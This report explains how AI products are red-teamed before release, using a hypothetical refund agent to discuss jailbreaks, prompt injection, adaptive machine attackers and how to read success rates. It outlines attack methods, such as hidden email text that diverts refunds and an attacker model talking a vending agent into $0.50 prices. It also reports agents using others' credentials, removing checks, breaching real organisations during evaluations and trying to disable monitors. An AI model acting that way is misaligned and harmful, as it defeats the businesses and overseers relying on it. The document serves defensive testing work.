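# Testing AI Products Against Human and Machine Attackers Before Release

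## What it means to test an AI product against attackers

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or asking others to attack it, to find failures before real attackers do. The name comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought "red teams" who played the enemy. Computer-security specialists adopted it for exercises in which skilled hackers copy a real intruder's methods and try to break into a particular target. AI developers then borrowed the term and use it more loosely. Some testers apply it to almost any safety testing, whether or not anyone plays the enemy. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that it did not yet have settled best practices.

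### The model and the product

A hypothetical retailer wants to put a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write replies. This one answers customers in a chat window, reads the retailer's support mailbox, looks up orders, and can pay refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. The retailer rents the language model from a vendor and adds the rest itself: written instructions on refund policy, a filter that screens incoming messages, a connection to the order database, and permission to move money.

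An AI product, the defending system in a test, consists of a model that turns text into text and the filters, tools, data and permissions around it. A model's mistake about refund policy loses no money in the vendor's laboratory, but in a retailer's product it pays out cash. The rest of the product can also limit the harm. If a customer talks the model into approving $5,000, the payment software can still stop at $200. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers target the weakest link in a system, whether or not it is AI. They add that parts that are safe individually can fail in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts with proper controls. According to CSET, however, most red-teaming exercises examine a model in isolation because testers have limited time.

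An ordinary penetration test, in which security specialists look for a way into a computer system through mistakes in its software or settings, would also miss a good deal. Programmers can often repair such a mistake, like a web form that accepts malicious code, with a small change. But an attacker who persuades a language model to misbehave isn't exploiting a single faulty line of code, and many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues cite a review that found little overlap between computer-security red-teaming and AI red-teaming. None of the 69 papers on computer-security red-teaming described an attack on an AI component, while all 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, and the AI papers reported none of the scanning and preparation that security testers routinely do. The retailer needs both kinds of testing, since a thief may find it easier to steal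 a staff password than to manipulate the chatbot.

Red-teaming also differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can run it on several models and compare the results. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody has written down yet. "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" is one of eight lessons that Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew from attacking more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. A benchmark is repeatable, but its results can mislead if its questions don't test what they are meant to. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had counted as breaches of OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, that seven were borderline, and that two were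 plainly harmless. Red-teaming is limited in a different way, because it can prove that a product has a vulnerability but not that it has none.

### Attacks, attackers and what they can reach

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to produce what its developer forbids, as when a customer coaxes the refund agent into writing abuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text in, as when a customer overrides the refund policy with their own instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as an email. For example, a stranger could send the support mailbox a fake delivery notice with hidden text that diverts another shopper's refund.

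The boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injection varies a little from author to author. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack by the user. It attributes prompt injection to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence inside an email can work as a command. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by their victim. In this scheme, a jailbreaker works against the designer's intentions, and a prompt injector is an outsider who works against the user's. The customer who overrides the refund policy doesn't fit neatly into either category, although the retailer will probably meet that kind of attacker most often.

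Testers therefore need a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. One threat model for the refund agent describes a dishonest customer who wants money back for goods they have kept, knows only the replies on the screen, and can write in the chat window. Another describes a stranger who can only send email and never sees an answer. NIST calls the customer's capability query access and the stranger's resource control, which is the ability to change documents that the model will read. Two further capabilities, control of the training data and control of the model, concern the vendor more than the shop.

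What the attacker can see of the model matters as much. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- Full internals: the attacker can read the model's parameters, watch its internal states, and calculate which changes to an input would push the output in the desired direction.
- Outputs with scores: the attacker sees each reply along with numbers showing how likely the model rated the possible words.
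- Outputs only: the attacker sees the finished reply and nothing else.

Anyone defrauding the refund agent would normally see only its outputs. But if the vendor has published the model's parameters, a thief can download a copy and practise on it with full access to its internals. NIST notes that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so even a model with secret parameters is somewhat exposed.

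The last distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks against a system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something, sees how the particular defence responds, and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds against two defences that add text to the model's input. One marks the trusted passages with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A search program that built new attacks from its earlier ones succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence.

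They also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all, not how much breaking it would cost. A retailer has some reason to consider that cost, since nobody would rent a cluster of graphics processors to get one $200 refund, but somebody might for an attack that works on every order.

### How to read an attack success rate

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean two things. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once within the query budget, which is the number of attempts allowed.

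Suppose the retailer's testers write ten scenarios, each a different way of stealing from the shop, and try each one 100 times. Six scenarios succeed once, two succeed twice, and two never succeed. That is 10 successes in 1,000 tries, a success rate of 1% per attempt. But 8 of the 10 scenarios succeeded at least once, so the success rate per scenario is 80%. A manager who hears only the 1% may well release the product, though the 80% better describes the risk from a thief who has time for 100 tries.

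If every try has the same probability *p* of working, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that gives 63% for 100 tries and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison of two jailbreak methods had allowed the first method 392 responses per request and the second only one. The comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that the first method was more effective, but those rates can't show which method was better.

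They also tested repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single try. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Real attackers can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They learn from failure, which raises *p*, but a shop that locks an account after five odd messages limits *K* to five.

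A single company announcement can contain both kinds of figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model of that name, which OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It succeeded in 84% of the indirect prompt injection scenarios it was tested on against GPT‑5.1. Against the later GPT‑5.6 Sol, 0.05% of its direct prompt injections succeeded, counted per attempt. OpenAI had trained the later model on these attacks, so some of the fall surely reflects a real improvement. But the model, the type of attack and the unit of counting all changed between the two figures, so no one can work out from them how much safer the later model is.

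A person or program must also judge whether each attempt succeeded, and that judge makes errors. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each truly fail half the time. A judge that is right in 80% of cases on each system can still produce average failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it tends to miss successful attacks on the first and raise false alarms on the second. This problem is mild when the attacker wants a refund, because the ledger shows whether the money left, but much worse when the failure is something the product says.

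### People and machines as attackers

Two papers from 2022 established the two approaches, using human attackers and using machine attackers, though their results are now dated. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and a classifier to mark the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 failures, a rate of 3.7%. Training the attacking model to provoke more failures raised the rate above 40%, but the model mostly repeated one trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to testing by hand.

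Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. About 50 of them wrote some 80% of the attacks. Models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but plain language models did not. In both studies the worst outcome was harmful text, because neither chatbot could take actions such as moving money.

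As late as 2024, machine attackers often reused known strategies or came up with new ones that did not work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. GPT‑Red is much stronger, and one of its trials closely resembles the refund agent example. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, first in a simulation and then live. GPT‑Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

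"Testing against machines" can mean two things, and the vending-machine trial touches on both. The machine can be a test tool, which testers run because it is fast and does not tire. It stands in for any attacker, including people, so what matters is whether it finds the holes that real attackers would find. The machine can also be the attacker the product will face after release, such as a thief's program that sends the support mailbox a thousand variations of a message overnight. In that case, testers need to know how real attackers work. A shop could sensibly use machines as test tools even if all its thieves were human.

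OpenAI used GPT‑Red as a test tool, and its success suggests that a machine adversary could do the same damage. There is less evidence that machine adversaries are already attacking AI products. Sinha and colleagues report that real attackers use AI to assist or automate parts of their operations, but they are writing about attacks on computer systems in general.

This leads to four positions on testing before release. Some people would test against both human and machine attackers, because they see machines both as test tools and as future attackers. Many of them rely on the one-chance argument, which holds that a released system must withstand a capable attacker at the first real encounter, while the attacker can rehearse and retry. Others would rely mainly on machines, which they consider good enough test tools to stand in for most human attackers. OpenAI comes close to this view, although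 it still uses human testers. A third group, including Nasr and colleagues, would keep people at the centre of testing because, in their experience, skilled people still find attacks that machines miss. A fourth group puts little weight on testing before release, arguing that any test covers only one version of a product on one day, and that attackers keep working afterwards, with or without machines.

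## How human and machine testing is organised

People who hold these four positions disagree about who should attack the product, but they would run a test in much the same order. The organisers decide what the product must never do, choose the attackers, and set how much the attackers may know and how long they may try. After the attacks, they score the results, arrange repairs, retest, and decide whether to release the product. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have each described how they do this, but because they are describing their own work, their accounts are a better guide to procedure than to how much the testers missed.

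### Deciding what to attack

A testing team can begin with a list of known attacks or with the harm it fears. Microsoft's AI red team begins with the harm, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team asks what the product can do and where people will use it, works out what damage could follow, and only then looks at how an attacker might cause it. For the refund agent, the worst outcomes are a payment to the wrong person, a payment above $200, a customer's address shown to another customer, and an order changed by a stranger. Rude replies matter too, but less.

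Testers can also save time by knowing what the model can do. A small model may not understand instructions written in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks is probably a waste. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which made them more helpful and possibly easier to jailbreak.

For each threat, the team records the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. One of its examples is an indirect prompt injection, in which a scammer's email makes an assistant put a malicious link in its summary of the user's messages. The actor can also be an ordinary user who triggers harmful output by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than when someone does it deliberately, and they complain that most safety research overlooks it. So the retailer should also test whether an honest customer could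 lose a refund by describing a broken kettle badly.

Testing should also cover ordinary software. In one Microsoft exercise, testers found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated component, and that a specially made video file could give an attacker a path to internal systems. The repair was to update the component and isolate it, with no change to any AI model. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) reports that Google's testers likewise find that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company has built a model into a product and let it act.

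### Choosing the attackers

In-house testers can start early and see confidential material. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. Google's AI red team works with the company's older security red team. For example, the security specialists might break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can attack a model from there. A retailer has no AI red team, but it has security staff and people on the refunds desk who know how customers cheat.

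OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: outsiders discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, bring specialist knowledge, and make the assessment more independent. OpenAI chooses testers to suit the product. For GPT-4 it prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, and for DALL-E 3 it looked more at misinformation and bias. Testers of the DALL-E systems found that visual synonyms, meaning descriptions of harmless things that look like forbidden ones, could get past the filter for sexual images. OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. One drawback of using outside testers is that people with their own research or business interests get an early look at the product.

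Microsoft has increasingly turned to outside experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) describe calling in specialists when neither the team nor a language model could assess the risk of some content. In July 2026 the company announced its External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, saying that no internal team can match the languages, regional knowledge and technical fields that testing now demands. It has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, which fund general research rather than tests of particular products. A separate network of specialists will join red-teaming operations directly.

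Competitors and governments test models too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to give models to American and British government testers before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The government testers look for risks to national security and public safety, so they won't check whether a shop's chatbot can be tricked into breaking the shop's refund policy.

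A company can also open a copy of its product to a public competition and pay for successful attacks. This brings in a wide range of attackers, but gives the company less control over who learns which attacks work.

The testing contract affects what outsiders can conclude from the results. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* or redact any part of it. They also reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change, which readers have to take on trust. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that for later work METR will get access similar to an employee's and publish the results of its risk assessments. It also says that evaluators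 should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A retailer can easily set similar terms by agreeing in advance who may publish the findings and who may edit them.

### Access, time and number of tries

Testers need to know which version of the product they are attacking. Ahmad and colleagues compare four:

| Version under attack | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | The model's emerging abilities, in time to guide training | The behaviour of the finished product; an unrefined model can also understate what it will later be able to do |
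| Model with some safeguards, such as refusals | Whether the refusals hold | Filters and other protections outside the model |
| Pre-release product with model and system safeguards | Whether the protections work together | Account bans and other responses that begin after launch |
| Released product | How the whole product behaves, including enforcement | The chance to fix a problem before users meet it |

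The vendor can test the early versions. The retailer needs a copy of the finished agent with the same instructions, filter and payment limit, but with invented customers and orders.

Testers also need to know how much the company will tell them about its defences. OpenAI gives some testers open-ended instructions and others a fixed topic, a threat model and a reporting format. The instructions can describe the existing safeguards. This is usually the better choice for the refund agent, because otherwise the retailer pays specialists to rediscover its own filter. A patient thief, or one with a friend on the staff, would eventually learn the same things. A blind round is still worth a few hours if the retailer wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack.

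How testers access the product also matters. OpenAI's testers have used a programming interface, which lets them send messages in bulk; the ordinary product screen, which shows them what customers will see; and special platforms that display several answers side by side.

Human testing is best budgeted in hours and machine testing in tries, because people run out of time long before machines run out of queries. The number of tries also limits what a test with no successful attacks can prove. If one attack fails in all *n* independent tries, the highest success rate per try that fits that result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For example, 300 failures in a row rule out a rate much above 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1%. These limits apply only to that attack against that version of the product.

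### The machine attacker's loop

Most machine attackers repeat the same five steps, and people have a job at each:

1. Propose: the program writes a batch of messages aimed at one goal, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. People choose the goal and often supply the first examples.
2. Try: the program sends the messages to the test copy and records the replies and every action the agent takes. People decide what the program can reach.
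3. Score: a second program grades each attempt. People write the scale, which should reward partial progress. A flat refusal might earn 0, looking up a stranger's order 4, preparing a payment 8 and making it 10.
4. Keep the best: the program saves the attempts with the highest scores. People check that these aren't all one trick, the problem that Perez and colleagues met in 2022.
5. Revise: the program writes variations on the saved attempts and goes back to trying them. People decide when to stop.

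The program improves mostly because of the partial scores. If it were scored only on whether the money had moved, its first thousand failures would give it no guidance.

Microsoft's red team relies heavily on PyRIT, the company's open-source toolkit. PyRIT supplies sets of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt in another form, ready-made attack strategies and automatic scorers. It can also use versions of powerful models without safety restrictions to write jailbreaks. Fully manual testing became impractical as the number of products grew, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a major shift to testing by people with automated support.

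In 2024, OpenAI used automation mainly to extend what human testers had found. It now also gives what it calls auditor agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour, according to its *How we measure alignment*. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds and adapts the next attempt. An attacker can use the same process, but auditors look for models that break rules on their own initiative. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing checks that blocked their progress.

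Red teams at Google used to simulate attackers through manual exercises, but Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, now recommends that a team build its own attacking agent piece by piece. The team first automates one part of an exercise, such as gathering information about the target, adds another part in the next exercise, and eventually connects the parts under a coordinating program. Fabian expects criminals who attack at scale to adopt agents first, and worries that these agents may finish an attack before a human analyst has read the alert. But he concedes that there is little concrete intelligence so far on what real attackers are building. Google's agent will therefore imitate predicted attackers, and how realistic its results are will depend on how accurate the prediction is.

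### Scoring and appeals

The ledger shows whether a payment scenario succeeded, but finding other failures requires reading the conversations. Reading thousands by hand would take weeks, so testers usually give a language model written criteria and have it mark each one. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only specialists can mark accurately.

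Judges make fairly predictable errors. According to advice that Anthropic published in November 2026, summarised in Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, they may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own developer. A judge might, for example, pass a harmful reply because it includes a warning. Kumari also reports that in a separate Anthropic benchmark, a model agreed with experienced researchers on the quality of research proposals in 60% of cases. Marking attacks is a different task, so the figure is of little use for predicting how often a judge would agree with people there, but it does show that agreement should be measured rather than assumed.

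Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, measured a judge, though they built it to monitor live use of Anthropic's models. After each reply, the model assesses its own conversation and gives it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest. Because the method was scored against another program, any error that both programs make goes undetected.

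When real failures are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. If 50 of 10,000 test conversations are real failures, a judge with the same rates catches 39 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. Only 28% of its flags are real failures, and a manager who counted flags would report 139 failures instead of 50.

A machine attacker makes this worse because it saves whatever scores well. If the judge wrongly gives high marks to some kind of harmless reply, the attacker will collect hundreds of them, and the errors will pile up in the attempts that testers most want to read. This is the main practical reason to keep human appeals. Programmers can ask a person to review a harmless reply they think the judge marked as a failure, and testers can do the same for a successful attack the judge missed. Suppose the agent pays nothing but tells a customer in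 writing that a $900 refund is on its way. The conversation would pass criteria about payments, yet the customer could use the message in a dispute. A person would see the problem and add it to the criteria.

According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic also recommends checking automatic graders against human experts. It advises grading whole conversations as well, because people often extract harmful material by escalating gradually. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, a model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

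A model can greatly reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. An internal setting had switched off both the biological-weapons filter and its log for eleven months on platforms where contractors rate model replies. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review nearly 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. People read the remaining 62, plus a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly worrying misuse. However, reading flagged exchanges can't reveal any misuse that Sonnet 5 missed.

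### Repair, retesting and release

OpenAI asks its testers to record each finding in a standard form, usually with the conversation, the type of problem, its severity and the reasons for that rating. Staff then sort the findings. Ahmad and colleagues describe this step as hard because staff must decide whether an existing policy covers the example, and write or change a rule if none does. The retailer will soon face the same problem. For example, if a customer with a sad story gets a $40 refund two days after the deadline, someone must decide whether that is a successful attack or good service before it can be counted.

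At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and the product teams fix them. Google's testers write up their exercises as attack narratives for the relevant teams. Separating testing from repair means testers don't have to evaluate their own fixes.

Choosing the right repair matters more than making it quickly. The retailer can reword the agent's instructions, tighten the filter or take away a permission. A reworded instruction may stop one attack but not similar ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a model that reads untrusted input can produce any output. On that assumption, the important limits, such as the $200 cap, belong in the payment software.

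Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that fixing one failure creates others when teams lack good tests. For example, a stricter refund filter could easily turn away honest customers. A retest therefore needs to include the old attacks, new attacks by someone who knows about the repair, and ordinary requests. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models before it was satisfied. Its red team also suggests having attackers and defenders work side by side continually, which may do more to make attacks harder than a single round.

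Human findings can become reusable tests. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its human testers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the product refused or safely rewrote each one. Such tests are easy to rerun, but they become outdated, and newer models are better at noticing that a situation is artificial. This can make a model look worse in tests. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about what a test requires respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. A retailer can address this by making the invented orders in its tests look like real ones.

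After testing, someone decides whether to release the product. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), test results inform decisions about whether a model is ready, which safeguards ship with it, and what to work on next. OpenAI combines scores with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. Neither company lets a test score alone decide release, which is sensible but leaves room for wishful thinking. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, warned in 2024 that without hard constraints it is easy to reason one's way into cutting corners, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. Ahmad and colleagues want red-teaming to come with thresholds set by someone outside the company. A retailer can at least write its pass criteria before the first attack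 and leave final approval to someone who is accountable for losses and has no launch date to meet.

The signature covers only one version of the product. A new instruction, tool or filter can bring back a vulnerability that was already fixed, and so can an unrequested model update from the vendor. The retailer should rerun the saved tests after any of these changes, and also try new attacks when the product gains a new permission.

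### Keeping the test contained

Testers can do damage themselves, so Google's rules of engagement limit them to systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, and they attack synthetic accounts so that they never touch real customer data. They also keep a detailed log, which protects the testers and the live systems, helps defenders tell an exercise from a real attack, and lets both sides check afterwards what the defenders noticed. Ahmad and colleagues add two precautions: restricting access to working attacks, which could help criminals, and protecting testers who spend their days with disturbing material through fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

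The best-known containment failures of 2026 happened in tests of offensive capability, which measure how well an AI system can attack a target, usually a dummy. In one of the thousands of safety tests Anthropic ran in October 2024, for instance, a staff member launched a thousand copies of a program to break into simulated targets. Tests of the refund agent instead make the AI product the target and check whether it withstands attack.

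In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the agents had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In both cases the barrier around the test failed, and capable agents pursuing a goal continued into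 other people's systems.

How much the barrier was to blame is disputed. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence that the models had bad goals. It later backed away from the letter, according to a critic's list included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A better barrier would be enough if misconfiguration was the whole problem, but if the models' behaviour contributed, someone also has to monitor what happens inside the barrier.

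Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need that access. In October 2026, OpenAI described how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable them.

A retailer's machine attacker is much less dangerous if it can only send messages to the test copy. It needs no internet access or real email account. The test copy needs similar limits, because a refund agent still connected to the bank will pay out real money when an attack works.

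### An illustrative plan for the refund agent

The figures below are invented for a medium-sized retailer. They show how the parts fit together and are not an industry standard.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Threat models | A dishonest customer in the chat window; a stranger who can only send email |
| Scenarios | 12 in total. Eight are severe: payment to the wrong person, payment above $200, another customer's data or order. Four are lesser: a refund within the limit that breaks shop policy |
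| People and hours | Test lead, 40; engineer who builds the test copy and runs the machine attacker, 45; two hired specialists, 60 between them; a refunds-desk employee, 12; two reviewers for scores and appeals, 20 between them; finance director, 3. Total: 180 |
| Access | Testers know the instructions, filter and limits. The copy holds invented customers and has no link to the bank or the real mailbox |
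| Machine queries | 1,000 per scenario in each round, for at most three rounds, then 300 repeats of the strongest attack in each scenario. Maximum: 39,600 |
| Scoring | The ledger for payments, an automatic judge for conversations. Reviewers read every claimed success and 50 random failures per round, and decide appeals |
| Pass criteria | No severe success in the last round or in the repeats; at most 6 successes in 300 repeats for each lesser scenario; the payment software rejects all 50 forbidden payments that the engineer sends it directly; the agent handles at least 190 of 200 ordinary requests correctly |
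| Stopping rule | Testing ends after a full round with no new severe failure. If the third round still finds one, the retailer launches the agent without the power to pay. If a test touches a real customer or outside system, the engineer shuts it down at once |
| Signature | The finance director, who can refuse; the launch manager cannot overrule |
| Repetition | Saved attacks and ordinary requests after every change; a new exercise after a new permission or a new model |

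The 300 repeats are the weakest part of the plan. Even if every attempt fails, the true success rate could still be 1% per attempt. At that rate, a customer whose account locks after five odd messages would have about a 5% chance of getting through, and a stranger who keeps emailing from new addresses faces no such lock. The retailer could pay for 3,000 repeats, which would lower the 1% to 0.1% if they all failed. It would do better to have the payment software send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, because the stranger would then gain nothing by persuading the agent.

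## The case for testing against both: a defender gets only one chance

The retailer plans to pay for two specialists and up to 39,600 machine attempts before any customer uses the refund agent. A finance director could fairly question the expense and delay, but repairing the agent after release may be too late, because a thief can fail a thousand times and still succeed, and the shop may lose something in one night that it can't get back.

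### The argument step by step

Researchers and security companies often make parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have published a standard statement of the whole. The numbered version below is a reconstruction.

1. After an organisation releases an AI product, the product stays the same for some time, perhaps hours and perhaps months.
2. During that time, attackers can study the product, rehearse on a copy or a similar model, and try again after each failure.
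3. Attackers can do some kinds of harm that nobody can undo.
4. Real attackers include both people and machines.
5. Testers of one kind miss some attacks that attackers of the other kind would find.
6. So the organisation should suffer its first defeats in a test, where they cost little, and both people and machines should do the attacking.

Few people dispute premise 2. Cisco compared how well 15 models withstood single messages and longer conversations, and it included the longer ones because "Real adversaries iterate." Cisco sells security products, but the point hardly depends on that. Defenders also have a practical reason to rehearse defeats. Conventional security teams can learn from long records of past break-ins, but real attacks on AI have so far been rare, so Google Cloud treats red-teaming as one of its most important ways to prepare.

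Premise 5 is easy to leave out, but the conclusion about who should test doesn't follow without it, because premise 4 covers only who attacks. If a program could find every hole that human thieves use, the retailer could protect itself from people without hiring human testers. Those who would test against both and those who would rely mainly on machines disagree largely about premise 5.

### What "one chance" can mean

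People can mean at least three things by "one chance", and the argument is stronger for some than for others.

With a release, a defender's one chance lasts from launch until the next repair. The retailer gets one chance with each version of its agent. If it can change its filter in an hour, it is exposed to a newly discovered attack for an hour. A company that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it never gets a second chance with that model.

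In the irreversible version, a single failure can do permanent harm. If the agent tells a man where his former wife now lives, fixing the agent later does not help her, even if it has handled a million other conversations well.

In the fresh-start version, the defender is one of the many AI products that start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The thief remembers the first thirty-nine attempts when making the fortieth, but the refund agent has no record of them, so each conversation is its only chance to recognise the attack.

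The one-chance argument is about when a defender can learn, and it is a reason to lose early, in private tests. It differs from the old computer security saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must succeed every time. That saying is about how many successes each side needs. It also applies to a system that its owners have repaired every week for twenty years, and it gives no reason to lose early.

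Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who warn about superintelligent AI make a much larger claim, that humanity must align such a system with its interests on the first critical try because nobody would survive a failure and learn from it. The AI is the attacker in their argument, while the retailer's refund agent is the target. Yudkowsky also doubts that tests on weaker systems would reveal what a much stronger one will do. The retailer has an easier problem because its test copy can be almost identical to the product it releases.

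### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt on the refund agent independently has a 0.5% chance of working, about the rate recorded for one model in a large public prompt-injection competition. A thief's chance of at least one success is then 39% after 100 attempts, just over 50% after 139, and 99% after 1,000. A program can make 1,000 attempts overnight.

The same arithmetic makes a clean test much less reassuring. The 300 clean repeats in the retailer's plan are still consistent with a success rate of 1%, at which a thief with 1,000 attempts is almost certain to get through. To keep the chance of any success in *N* attempts below 5%, the retailer needs the success rate per attempt, *p*, to be no more than about 0.05/*N*. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 3/*p* failed attacks, or 60*N*, so an agent that will face 1,000 attempts would need about 60,000 clean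 trials. Two specialists with 60 hours between them can't run that many, but a program can. This is the simplest case for machine testing, but the result covers only the attacks the program tries.

The formula is inaccurate when some attacks work better than others. Suppose that half of all attack methods work 1% of the time, and that the other half never work because the payment software blocks them. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but a thief who picks one method at random and repeats it 1,000 times has about a 50% chance of success, well below the 99% the formula gives. The formula therefore overstates the danger from a thief who never changes method, but it understates the danger from one who learns which methods work.

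Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, dropped the assumption of equal odds and gave each query its own elicitation probability, the share of the model's replies to that exact query that show the forbidden behaviour. With one reply per query, the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the elicitation probability of query *i*. Many queries that look safe in a small test have a tiny but nonzero elicitation probability.

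Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst one will be at a larger scale. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test and convert each to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The statistics of extreme events, which engineers also use to estimate rare floods, suggest that these scores should follow a nearly straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

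Here one query in *n* scores at least ψ, and the ten points determine *a* and *b*. Extending the line to a larger *n* predicts the probability for the worst query in a deployment of that size.

They tested this on requests, written by another model, for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all settings for this measure, the figure was 72%. Forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

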